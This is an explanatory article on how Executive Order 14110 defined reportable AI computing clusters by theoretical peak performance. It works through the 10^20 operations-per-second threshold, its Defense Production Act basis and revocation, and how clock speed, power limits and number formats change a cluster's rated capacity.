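# Legal definitions of computing cluster capacity based on theoretical peak performance

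## The 2023 reporting trigger and the terms needed to read it

A computing cluster is a group of computers that work together on one job over a fast network. Training a leading AI system takes a very large cluster, so cluster size gives a government some idea of who could build such a system. As its legal measure of size, the United States chose theoretical peak performance, the number of arithmetic operations per second a cluster would carry out if every arithmetic unit in every chip were busy all the time. An executive order of October 2023, in force until January 2025, told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, built or held a cluster with a high enough peak.

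*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues for regulating AI through its hardware because big clusters are hard to hide, owners can shut people out of them, and only a few firms make the chips. It also says that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That is reasonable for a count of chips, but turning the count into one legal number is harder. Two competent engineers can give the same cluster ratings that differ by a factor of several if they assume different kinds of arithmetic.

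### The wording

The definition sits in section 4.2(b)(ii) of Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It is a single clause, and a cluster had to meet all of it:

- There had to be "a set of machines", with no minimum number.
- The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
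- They had to be "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", meaning more than 100 billion bits per second. "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of links through other equipment joins them.
- The set needed a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 "integer or floating-point operations per second".
- That capacity had to be "for training AI".

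The last three words can be read in two ways. They could describe the cluster's purpose, in which case the definition would not cover a cluster that only runs finished models for customers. Or they could describe its capacity, in which case the figure to compute is the rate at which the hardware could do the arithmetic of training, whatever its owner uses it for. Their position directly after "operations per second" favors the second reading, but nothing else in section 4.2 settles the question.

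The order requires a networking speed "over" 100 Gbit/s and sets the figure for models at "greater than" 10^26, but it describes cluster capacity as "of" 10^20. Presumably the drafters meant at least 10^20. Section 3, the order's list of definitions, has no entry for cluster, machine or datacenter.

### Operations, rates and chips

In the usual engineering sense, an operation is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. The computation in neural networks, the technology behind current AI, consists almost entirely of these operations. A network repeatedly multiplies an input by a stored weight and adds the result to a running total, a pair of steps engineers call a multiply-accumulate. A chip's rating is half as high if each multiply-accumulate counts as one operation rather than two.

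The White House order does not specify how many operations a multiply-accumulate counts as. It defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An assignment stores a value, so a literal reader could count three operations in a multiply-accumulate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and industrial surveys, later proposed a standing regulation in the Federal Register (2024) with a note that sets the count at two, "consistent with industry conventions".

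Computers store floating-point numbers in a form of scientific notation. Like 6.02 × 10^23, each has a short string of digits and an exponent, though the base is usually 2. This lets very large and very small values fit in the same space. Integers are whole numbers stored without an exponent. A number format specifies how a chip stores a number and how many bits it uses. FP64 and FP8 are floating-point formats of 64 and 8 bits, and INT8 is an 8-bit integer format. Shorter formats are less precise, but chips generally process them faster. The 2023 order covers "integer or floating-point" operations and does not specify a format.

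FLOP stands for floating-point operation, and FLOP/s is the number of those operations performed per second. OP/s is a broader term that also covers integer operations. The order sets one threshold of 10^26 for the total operations used to train a model and another of 10^20 for the operations a cluster can perform per second. People often write "FLOPS" for both the total and the rate, so readers can mistake the two thresholds for a strict and a lenient version of the same limit.

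Nearly all of a modern cluster's speed comes from accelerators, chips that do AI's matrix arithmetic many operations at a time. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia's H100, the standard accelerator when Biden signed the order, has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit format, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to reach a peak of 10^20.

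In ordinary datacenter usage, a machine is one server, a box that holds several accelerators, often eight, together with general-purpose processors, memory and network ports. "Cluster" is a looser term. Sastry and colleagues apply it to any amount of computing power "that can be viewed as a single system", even if its parts are far apart, though they note that AI clusters usually sit in large datacenters because communication over distance is inefficient. The order uses the term more narrowly. Engineers would treat a system that spans two sites as one cluster, but under the text of section 4.2, the Commerce Department would not obviously do so.

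### How the cluster figure relates to the model figure

Section 4.2(b) has a separate trigger for AI models. It covers any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences such as DNA. Dividing a total by a rate gives a time:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds

This is about 11.6 days, the time a cluster exactly at the cluster reporting threshold would need to train a model up to the model reporting threshold if it ran at full peak throughout. Real training runs do not sustain that peak, so they would take longer.

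Section 4.2 gives no reason for either number, and neither appears to have been derived from the other. The cluster trigger did not guarantee advance notice of every reportable model. Nobody had to report a cluster with a tenth of the threshold speed, 10^19 operations per second. At full peak, such a cluster would pass 10^26 operations, the model threshold, in 116 days, and training runs of several months are feasible. A cluster at the speed threshold could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for about thirty models at the model threshold, or for many more smaller ones that no one would have to report.

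The cluster trigger is set far above the hardware needed to train a biological model to its reporting threshold of 10^23 operations. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach that threshold in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A cluster a thousand times smaller, on the order of 100 H100s, would take the same 11.6 days as before. Anyone worried about biological models therefore had to rely on the model trigger.

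### The duty to report and its legal basis

Section 4.2(a)(ii) required any person or organization that obtained, built or held a cluster of the defined size to tell the government that the cluster existed, where it was, and "the amount of total computing power available in each cluster". The requirement is broad enough to include a university, or a company that rents out computing power but trains no models of its own. "Available" does not appear in the threshold's wording. It might mean the theoretical maximum, as in the threshold, or the power the owner can actually use, and the order does not specify which.

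Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting duty. He told the department to set the technical conditions in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. The figures of 100 Gbit/s and 10^20 applied until the department set its own. In September 2024 BIS proposed revised conditions in a quarterly reporting rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists that rule as never finalized, and the interim figures remained in effect for as long as the order did.

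An executive order needs legal authority to impose a reporting duty on private firms. Biden's AI order relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which includes a power to obtain information from businesses. It did not use Title I, which lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other customers, or Title III, which lets the government finance production capacity. Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), presidents have since used it for purposes as varied as missile production and baby formula.

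Section 705 of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, allows the president to require reports from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as necessary to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no adequate data already exist elsewhere. Anyone who willfully fails to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a company that can afford 100,000 accelerators, so the prison term is the more serious penalty. The government may not publish what a company reports in confidence unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense.

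BIS argued in the Federal Register that a statute about military supply covers a register of AI clusters. The president's power under that statute had passed to BIS through Executive Order 13603 and the Commerce Department. BIS reasoned that makers of aircraft, signals equipment and security software already build AI models into their products, so the government needs to know how many American companies are developing the most capable models or "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" them. It also needs to know whether those models are reliable, whether attackers could disable or manipulate them, and what an adversary might do with them.

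Most of this argument concerns models. Officials cannot judge a model's reliability from a cluster's location and peak speed, and these details bear on security only loosely, by showing officials where the hardware is. Cluster reports do let officials count who could build a frontier model, including firms that have not announced any plan to. That count is close to the "industry studies" Congress had in mind in 2003, so on this point the duty to report clusters seems to have a stronger statutory basis than the accompanying demand for safety-test results.

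### The same wording for foreign customers

The definition appears again in section 4.2(c), which concerns foreigners who rent computing power from American cloud companies. Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring cloud providers to report any foreign person who trains a large model on their services if the model could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to give the provider the same information.

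For foreign customers, section 4.2(c) also left the department to determine which models qualified and set an interim test. A model met the test if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the cluster conditions in section 4.2(b), which section 4.2(c) repeats almost word for word. Section 4.2(b) treats the model figure and the cluster figure as separate triggers, either of which is enough, whereas section 4.2(c) requires both. A customer who spread 10^26 operations over four months on a cluster at a tenth of the threshold would therefore have fallen outside the interim test, though the resulting model would be the same as one trained on a qualifying cluster.

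Section 4.2(c) also had a different legal basis. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks declared in April 2015, not on the Defense Production Act.

### Revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), lists it as item (ggg) among dozens of Biden-era measures and gives no reason specific to AI. Three days later, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, which Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, an annotated copy of the US Code's AI provisions, reprints in full. The new order directed Trump's advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that hindered American dominance in AI.

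Both statutes outlasted the order. In March 2025 Trump told Congress that the cyber emergency of 2015 remained in effect. The Defense Production Act lapsed in October and November 2025 and has since been extended for short periods, first to January 2026 and then to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a further extension in its August text for a stopgap funding law. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) gave the Act's new expiry as December 2026 and reported Trump's view that the Act already lets the government rein in AI threats. A lapse might not end the reporting power immediately, because section 705 provides for it to continue for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect.

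A president could therefore order cluster reports again without a new law from Congress. No one has to file them now, and the 2023 definition matters mainly as a model that people drafting other rules can copy or amend.

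## How a cluster's theoretical maximum is calculated

To calculate a cluster's theoretical maximum, a company multiplies three numbers that describe a chip's design and adds up the results for all the chips. It can do this before buying any machines, because the calculation doesn't require running the cluster. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding which numbers to multiply is harder, and the text of the 2023 order gives little guidance on that.

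### The formula

An internal clock sets the pace of a chip, and in each clock cycle the chip can complete a fixed number of operations. Its peak is that number times the number of cycles in a second. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper from Nvidia, split the operations per cycle into two factors, because a GPU consists of many identical blocks of circuitry:

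chip peak = number of blocks × operations per block per cycle × cycles per second

Nvidia calls these blocks streaming multiprocessors. A cluster's peak is the sum of its chips' peaks. This sum does not account for time that chips spend waiting for data or for each other, so doubling the number of chips exactly doubles the peak.

For the H100 SXM, the version of the H100 that goes into large AI servers, the calculation in a 16-bit format is:

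132 blocks × 4,096 operations × 1.83 billion cycles per second = 989 trillion operations per second

This matches Nvidia's published rating. The 4,096 comes from the matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. Each block has four, and each can do 512 multiply-accumulates per cycle. The block can therefore do 2,048 per cycle, or 4,096 operations if each multiply-accumulate counts as two.

Nvidia's later GB200 is a module that joins two GPUs to one host processor, the general-purpose chip that runs the server's software. For each of the two GPUs, the calculation is:

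148 blocks × 8,192 operations × 2.062 billion cycles per second = 2,500 trillion operations per second

At these ratings, a cluster reaches the 10^20 reporting threshold with about 101,000 H100s or 40,000 GB200 GPUs. Each GB200 module contains two GPUs, so confusing modules with GPUs would make the calculated peak wrong by a factor of two.

The same method works for older chips. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a contributor divides published ratings by the number of blocks and the operations per cycle to get the clock speed. Each result matches the clock speed Nvidia publishes.

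| Chip | Blocks | Operations per block per cycle | Clock (GHz) | 16-bit peak (trillion per second) | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 PCIe | 80 | 1,024 | 1.367 | 112 | 893,000 |
| A100 | 108 | 2,048 | 1.410 | 312 | 321,000 |
| H100 PCIe | 114 | 4,096 | 1.620 | 756 | 132,000 |
| H100 SXM | 132 | 4,096 | 1.830 | 989 | 101,000 |
| GB200 (one GPU) | 148 | 8,192 | 2.062 | 2,500 | 40,000 |

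As the table shows, "H100" is not specific enough for a legal calculation. The PCIe card has fewer working blocks and a slower clock than the SXM version. A third version, the H100 NVL, has the same 132 blocks as the SXM, but *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) gives its peak as 835 trillion. A cluster of 110,000 SXM chips would be reportable, with a peak of about 1.09 × 10^20, but a cluster of the same number of NVL chips (about 9.2 × 10^19) or PCIe cards (about 8.3 × 10^19) would not.

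None of these versions uses the whole chip. According to Nvidia's white paper on the H100, the full design has 144 blocks. Counting all of them would raise the rating to about 1,079 trillion, but the published ratings exclude the blocks that customers cannot use.

### What the order settled

The order uses a theoretical maximum, so a measured speed does not qualify. The capacity is for a connected set of machines, so the owner has to add up the whole set instead of reporting each server separately. The order accepts integer or floating-point operations and ties the capacity to training AI. It specifies little else, leaving open the clock speed, which arithmetic units to include, how to treat power limits, and which chips to count.

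The US Department of Commerce had been much more thorough with an earlier peak measure used in export controls, for which it published a 32-page guide, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006).

Some of the open choices matter far more than others. Each row after the first changes one choice in the published H100 SXM calculation.

| Choice | Peak (trillion per second) | H100s needed for 10^20 |
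|---|---|---|
| Published 16-bit rating | 989 | 101,000 |
| Multiply-accumulate counts as one operation | 495 | 202,000 |
| Multiply-accumulate counts as three operations | 1,484 | 67,000 |
| Highest clock speed of the rest of the chip | 1,071 | 93,000 |
| Average clock speed in a sustained test | 731 | 137,000 |
| General-purpose units only, 32-bit | 67 | 1,490,000 |
| Matrix and general-purpose units added together | 1,056 | 95,000 |

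### One multiply-accumulate, two operations

In a note in its 2024 proposed rule, published in the Federal Register, BIS writes the multiply-accumulate as D = A × B + C and counts it as two operations. BIS correctly calls this the industry convention. Qualcomm (2024), which makes chips for phones and laptops, calculates operations per second as two times the number of multiply-accumulate units times their frequency. HPC Challenge, a set of supercomputer benchmarks, also counts a combined multiply and add as two floating-point operations. The convention is therefore used for both integer ratings of small devices and 64-bit ratings of supercomputers.

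A multiplication and an addition could arguably count as one operation, because modern chips carry them out together in a single step. That would halve every rating, reducing the GB200's GPU to 1,250 trillion and letting a company own 200,000 H100s without reaching the threshold. With a literal count of three, a cluster of about 67,000 H100s would reach the threshold.

Whichever count a company uses, it has to use the same one for the cluster's speed and for the total operations in a training run. Halving both leaves the estimated training time unchanged, but halving only the speed wrongly doubles it.

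The note counts D = A × B + C as two operations, but the proposed rule does not define the letters. BIS's count makes sense only if A, B, C and D are single numbers, which is how an engineer would read it. Pedersen and colleagues use the same expression for a single instruction to a matrix unit, where each letter stands for a grid of numbers. On the V100, one such instruction performs 8,192 operations.

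### Which clock speed

A chip can have more than one maximum clock speed. Pedersen and colleagues explain that the H100 SXM's matrix units reach at most 1,830 MHz in the shorter formats used for AI, while the rest of the chip can reach 1,980 MHz. Using the higher number from a specification sheet would overstate the 16-bit peak by 8 percent. For a cluster of 95,000 H100s, that error would raise the total past the threshold, from 9.4 × 10^19 to 1.02 × 10^20.

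Nvidia has not published a separate clock speed for the GB200's matrix units, so Pedersen and colleagues used the general figure of 2,062 MHz. The result agreed with the published rating, which is good evidence that the figure is correct, though less direct than a specification for the matrix units would be.

Supercomputer rankings have run into the same problem. Bederián (2021), in *Theoretical peak performance of DGX A100*, a message to a mailing list on cluster computing, took apart the listed peak of Frontera, an American supercomputer:

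8,008 machines × 56 cores × 32 operations per cycle × 2.7 billion cycles per second = 38,746 trillion operations per second

The 2.7 GHz is the processor's ordinary clock speed, but to complete 32 operations per cycle, the processor has to use special instructions that slow it to between 1.8 and 2.4 GHz. Bederián concluded that the listed peak was off by 12 to 33 percent, and that most clusters in the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, had wrong peak figures. Since these errors appeared in public figures for well-known machines, a company filling in a confidential government form could easily make the same mistake.

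A theoretical peak calculated from a chip's boost clock is not always a true maximum. Chip makers usually publish a boost clock, a speed the chip can reach when it has spare power and cooling. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) compared the published boost clocks of several Nvidia GPUs with the speeds they reached in a physics benchmark. Most ran 5 to 16 percent faster than the boost clock, which the paper describes as a guaranteed minimum.

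An H100, by contrast, may not be able to sustain its published peak during heavy matrix work, the very work the rating describes. Pedersen and colleagues ran a large 16-bit matrix multiplication continuously on one and sampled its clock a thousand times a second. The clock ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352 MHz, because the chip slows itself to stay within its power and temperature limits. At that average speed, even fully occupied matrix units would deliver only 731 trillion operations per second, about three quarters of the rating.

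Testing a chip would not give a regulator an easy answer either, because the result depends on the test's settings. Nvidia's measuring tool, Nsight Compute, locks the chip's clock while it runs. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) reports that the tool held a GB200 at 1.094 GHz, against a boost clock of 2.062 GHz, and that programs took more than 1.8 times as long as in normal use. With the lock off, the timings were within 3 percent of normal.

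The simplest legal definition would use the manufacturer's published rating for a given number format. Officials can look up this rating, and it does not change with temperature or workload.

### Which arithmetic units

Besides its matrix units, every GPU has general-purpose arithmetic units, which handle the parts of a program that are not matrix multiplication. In each cycle, one block of an H100 can do 4,096 operations in 16-bit format on its matrix units but only 256 in 32-bit format on its general-purpose units. At 1,980 MHz, all the chip's general-purpose units together can do 67 trillion operations per second. If only these units counted, a cluster would need about 1.5 million H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second, and the reporting duty would not have applied to anyone for years.

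The order's phrase "for training AI" suggests that the peak should include the matrix units, since a peak without them would be almost irrelevant to training. In one layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8 percent of operations, according to a figure cited by Pedersen and colleagues.

The order's wording does not exclude adding the two together, and a stricter reader might want to, since a theoretical maximum would seem to have every unit running at once. That would raise the H100's figure by about 7 percent, to 1,056 trillion. But chip makers publish a separate peak for each kind of unit and format, and readers of the order in 2023 would not have expected to add them.

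### Power limits

Operators can limit the power a GPU draws, and a GPU with less power runs at a lower clock speed. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 SXM's power as configurable, up to 700 watts, but it gives only one peak for each kind of unit and number format, regardless of the power setting.

Power limits can have a large effect on actual speed. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested the H100 and its successor, the H200, on 64-bit matrix multiplication at limits from 200 to 700 watts. Speed rose steeply up to 400 watts, but each step above 500 watts added only about 10 percent. At the same limit, the H100 was slightly faster than the H200 because the newer chip's memory uses more of the available power. Nvidia gives the two chips the same arithmetic ratings, so a sum of ratings would not reflect this difference.

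Large AI companies use these limits. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. At the published rating, the site's theoretical peak is about 2.1 × 10^20, twice the threshold. Each GPU can draw up to 1,200 watts, but Meta planned for 960. Meta estimated that a GPU at 960 watts would train models 2.4 times as fast as an H100, compared with 2.5 times at full power.

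Meta accepted this small loss because it estimated that the same power budget could then support 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000. At the published rating, the theoretical peak of 86,000 GPUs is 16 percent higher, but Meta expected training throughput to rise by only about 11 percent. A lower power limit can therefore raise a site's legal figure, and by a larger percentage than it raises training throughput.

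The argument for letting a power limit lower a cluster's legal figure is that a site may be physically unable to run its chips at full power. Meta raised the limit on its GPUs to 1,020 watts each after installing them. Raising it to 1,200 watts would take another 15 megawatts for the GPUs alone, a tenth of the site's total supply.

The argument against adjusting the figure for a power limit seems stronger. A power limit is a software setting, and Meta's control system lowers it automatically when part of the electrical supply comes close to overload. A legal figure that followed the limit could change within seconds. It would also be easy to abuse. A company with 41,000 GB200 GPUs has a peak of 1.025 × 10^20, and a 4 percent reduction would take it below the threshold. The company could set a lower limit on the day it had to report and remove it the next day. The phrase "theoretical maximum"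 also fits the full rating better.

The answer may be different for the number a company must report once its cluster is over the threshold. Under the order, that number is the computing power "available", and Meta could reasonably argue that computing power its site cannot supply is not available.

### Which chips go into the sum

Host processors barely affect the total. A Frontera server, with 56 processor cores and no accelerators, has a listed peak of 4.8 trillion operations per second in 64-bit format. Eight H100s have a 16-bit peak of about 7,900 trillion. If each eight-H100 server in a threshold-sized cluster had processors like Frontera's, the processors would add about as much to the total as 60 more H100s. Measuring the processors in a shorter format would raise their share, but not enough to matter unless the cluster was right at the threshold.

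Whether chips in storage count is a bigger question. For exports, BIS's Export Administration Regulations require license applicants to add up the rating of each integrated circuit in the item they want to ship. That rule is harder to apply to a cluster, because its owner may have thousands of chips on site that are not part of it. Under the order, the capacity had to belong to machines connected by a network, so accelerators in boxes would not count, while servers that were installed and cabled but switched off probably would.

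The order is harder to apply to a cluster still under construction. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), it covers anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a "potential large-scale computing cluster". "Develop" and "potential" suggest that a half-built cluster could count, but the definition of a cluster describes machines that are already connected. The 2024 proposed rule would have made this clearer by requiring companies to notify BIS of clusters they planned to acquire or develop within the next six months, so they would have had to add up chips they had not yet received.

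### Exactly 10^20

The order specifies a capacity "of" 10^20 operations per second, while the proposed rule specifies "greater than" 10^20. The two differ only for a cluster whose theoretical peak is exactly 10^20. For example, 40,000 GB200 GPUs have that peak at their published rating of 2,500 trillion operations per second each. The order would presumably cover this cluster, but the proposed rule would not unless the owner added another GPU.

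Rounding is more likely to decide a real case. In an early version of its H100 white paper, Nvidia rated the SXM chip at 1,000 trillion operations per second and warned that the figure could change. At that rating, 100,000 H100s would have a peak of exactly 10^20. At the final rating of 989 trillion, their peak is 9.89 × 10^19, just short of the threshold under either text. Neither the order nor the proposed rule specifies whose rating to use or how to round it. Some companies, including Meta, also design accelerators for their own use, and these may have no published rating.

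## How the number format changes the rated capacity

A cluster's theoretical peak depends on the number format used, and the 2023 order doesn't specify one. Its phrase "integer or floating-point operations" covers every format a chip can handle, and the choice can move a cluster from below the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second to far above it. Nvidia publishes ratings for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs, the newest it sells. In TF32, which stores each number in 32 bits, the site's peak is 8 × 10^19 operations per second, just below the threshold. The peak rises to 1.6 × 10^20 in BF16, a 16-bit format, 7 × 10^20 in FP8, and 1.4 × 10^21 in FP4, which is fourteen times the threshold.

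These ratings and the ones below are dense, which means they leave out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

### Why shorter numbers run faster

A chip has a limited number of wires for carrying numbers to its arithmetic units, so halving the bits in each number lets the same wires carry twice as many numbers per clock cycle. Shorter numbers also need smaller multipliers. A multiplier circuit multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, much as in long multiplication, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. A BF16 number has 8 significant binary digits, so multiplying two of them takes 64 one-digit products. An FP8 number in one common layout has 4, so multiplying two of them takes 16.

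The rate usually only doubles, although by that count it could quadruple, because the wiring does not improve as fast and the circuits that add up the products shrink much less. The matrix units in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, produce their totals in a 32-bit format even when the inputs have only 4 bits, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a paper from Nvidia. On the H100, one block does 8,192 operations per cycle in 8 bits, twice its 16-bit figure. Google's Ironwood, a tensor processing unit (TPU), has the same ratio. The trade publication XPU.pub infers that Google fits two 8-bit multiply-accumulates onto each 16-bit data path.

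Nvidia has added shorter number formats over time. According to Pedersen and colleagues, it added BF16 in the A100's generation, FP8 in the H100's and FP4 in Blackwell.

Halving the number of bits in the format can more than double a chip's rated speed or leave it unchanged. On the GB300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, FP4 runs three times as fast as FP8. On Rubin, FP8 runs more than four times as fast as BF16. Google Cloud's page *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists the same rating in BF16 and FP8 for two older TPUs, the v5p and v6e. Ironwood was the first TPU to support FP8, so the older chips presumably handle FP8 numbers on their 16-bit circuits.

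### What shorter numbers lose

Shorter formats can represent fewer values, so the chip has to round more. BF16 stores 5.3 as 5.3125, an error of about 0.2 percent. FP8, in a common layout, stores it as 5.5, an error of about 4 percent. FP4 can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so it stores 5.3 as 6, an error of about 13 percent.

FP4 has so few values that it would be useless for AI without scaling. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, divides numbers into blocks of 16 and stores one FP8 scale factor for each block. If the largest number in a block is 0.012, a scale factor of 0.002 lets the chip store it as 6. Another 32-bit factor scales the whole grid of numbers. Scaling keeps the largest value in each block fairly accurate, but the chip still has to round the others to one of FP4's few values. In the example block, 0.005 becomes either 0.004 or 0.006.

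INT8 represents 256 evenly spaced whole numbers. It is about as coarse as FP8 overall, but it cannot cover very large and very small values at once.

### Ratings for four chips

The table gives each chip's peak in trillions of operations per second, followed by the number of chips needed to reach 10^20.

| Format | H100 SXM | GB200 (one GPU) | Rubin | TPU7x (Ironwood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 67 (1,490,000) | 40 (2,500,000) | 33 (3,030,000) | no rating |
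| BF16 | 989 (101,000) | 2,500 (40,000) | 4,000 (25,000) | 2,307 (43,300) |
| FP8 | 1,979 (50,500) | 5,000 (20,000) | 17,500 (5,700) | 4,614 (21,700) |
| INT8 | 1,979 (50,500) | 5,000 (20,000) | 250 (400,000) | 4,600 (21,700) |
| FP4 | no rating | 10,000 (10,000) | 35,000 (2,900) | no rating |

Most of these figures come from Nvidia's and Google's specifications. Nvidia's current Rubin page has no INT8 rating, so that figure comes from a fuller Nvidia table reproduced by Wccftech, a hardware news site. Google's page gives no INT8 rating for Ironwood, so that figure comes from StorageReview. The GB200's FP4 rating is consistent with a Tom's Hardware report that Rubin's 35,000 trillion operations per second is 3.5 times Blackwell's rate.

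A Rubin GPU is almost nine times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, and about a thousand times as fast as in FP64. The FP64 figure is open to dispute because Nvidia also lists 200 trillion operations per second for 64-bit matrix multiplication, which the chip reaches by emulating 64-bit arithmetic with shorter numbers.

The format also determines how the number of chips needed to reach a fixed threshold changes as chips improve. From the H100 to Rubin, that number falls by a factor of four in BF16 and by a factor of almost 18, from 50,500 to 2,900, in each chip's fastest format. It doubles in FP64 because Nvidia has devoted less of each new chip to that format. Nvidia's 100-megawatt site works out at 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, a site at the threshold would need about 62 megawatts if the law counted BF16 operations and 7 megawatts if it counted FP4. The FP4 site would fill 40 of Nvidia's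 72-GPU racks.

The phrase "integer or floating-point" can also affect the rated capacity. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* gives the largest group of connected v5p chips (8,960) a peak of 8.22 × 10^18 operations per second in INT8 and half that in BF16. Google lists no gain from FP8 on that chip, so a cluster of 150,000 v5p chips would be above the threshold on its integer rating and below it on every floating-point rating. On Rubin, by contrast, BF16 is 16 times as fast as integer arithmetic.

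The model threshold of 10^26 operations isn't tied to a number format either, so a threshold-sized cluster reaches it in 11.6 days only if the owner trains in the format used for the rating. About 2,900 Rubin GPUs have a peak of 10^20 operations per second in FP4. Training in BF16 would take them 101 days at full peak to reach the model threshold.

### Figures without a format

The order also required owners to report the total computing power of each cluster, again without naming a format. Such reports could have been as confusing as companies' public figures. When Google announced Ironwood, it claimed that a pod of 9,216 chips had 24 times the computing power of the supercomputer El Capitan, based on 42.5 × 10^18 operations per second for the pod and 1.742 × 10^18 for El Capitan. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that Google's figure was for FP8 and El Capitan's was for FP64.

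Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) write in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, a later post on Google's newest chips, that one network can link more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips for a total of over 1.7 × 10^21 operations per second. They do not state the number format for that total, but dividing it by the number of chips gives about 12.7 × 10^15 per chip, very close to the chip's FP4 rating of 12.6 × 10^15. An official who took the total for a BF16 figure would greatly overestimate the cluster's capacity.

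Markets for computing power have been more careful to specify the number format. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes futures contracts from the exchange operator CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data, whose unit is one H100 running in FP16 for an hour. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills by a unit of 312 trillion FP16 operations per second for an hour, which matches the A100's rating. Chinese statistics on total capacity use theoretical peaks in FP32. FP32 would suit an AI threshold badly, since Nvidia's 40,000-GPU site has an FP32 peak of only 5.2 × 10^18 operations per second, but two people applying it to the same site would get the same answer.

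### Whether "for training AI" selects a format

If the words "for training AI" describe a cluster's capacity rather than its purpose, only arithmetic that AI developers use in training should count. That would exclude FP64, which is used mainly for scientific simulation, and avoid the absurd result that a cluster would need millions of the newest GPUs to qualify.

The word "integer" is a problem for this reading, because it adds little if only training formats count. Developers mostly use INT8 to run finished models, and The Next Platform describes the v5p's INT8 rating as its figure for inference and the BF16 rating as its figure for training. The word is not quite redundant, because researchers have published methods for training in INT8. But the order uses the same phrase for its model thresholds, which suggests that the drafters wanted to cover any kind of arithmetic and did not think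 about which format to use.

Under this reading, a company in 2023 could have defended a threshold of 101,000 H100s using BF16 or half that number using FP8. BF16 was the safer choice for training, but FP8 was already arguable because the H100 supported it and researchers had published a paper on FP8 training in 2022.

### Training in 8 bits

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes FP8 training as widely adopted. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used FP8 for most of the heavy arithmetic in training its V3 model in 2024. According to its technical report on V3, DeepSeek also tested FP8 on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens, the short pieces of text from which a language model learns. With FP8, the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with BF16.

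A gap that small is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between training runs. So from 2024 at the latest, a reading limited to training formats would have had to include FP8, and a cluster would have needed about 50,500 H100s to reach the threshold.

### Training in 4 bits

The main public evidence on FP4 comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips that benefit from it. This evidence includes the 2025 paper and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on one of Nvidia's language models. Another source, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), compares training methods and was written by Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues from Nvidia, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat. In the table, model size is the number of parameters, or stored weights. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and the table gives the size of that part in brackets.

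| Source | Parameters | Tokens trained in NVFP4 | Compared with | How much higher the loss was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | under 1%, then just over 1.5% at the end |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | short BF16 segments | under 0.4% on average |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
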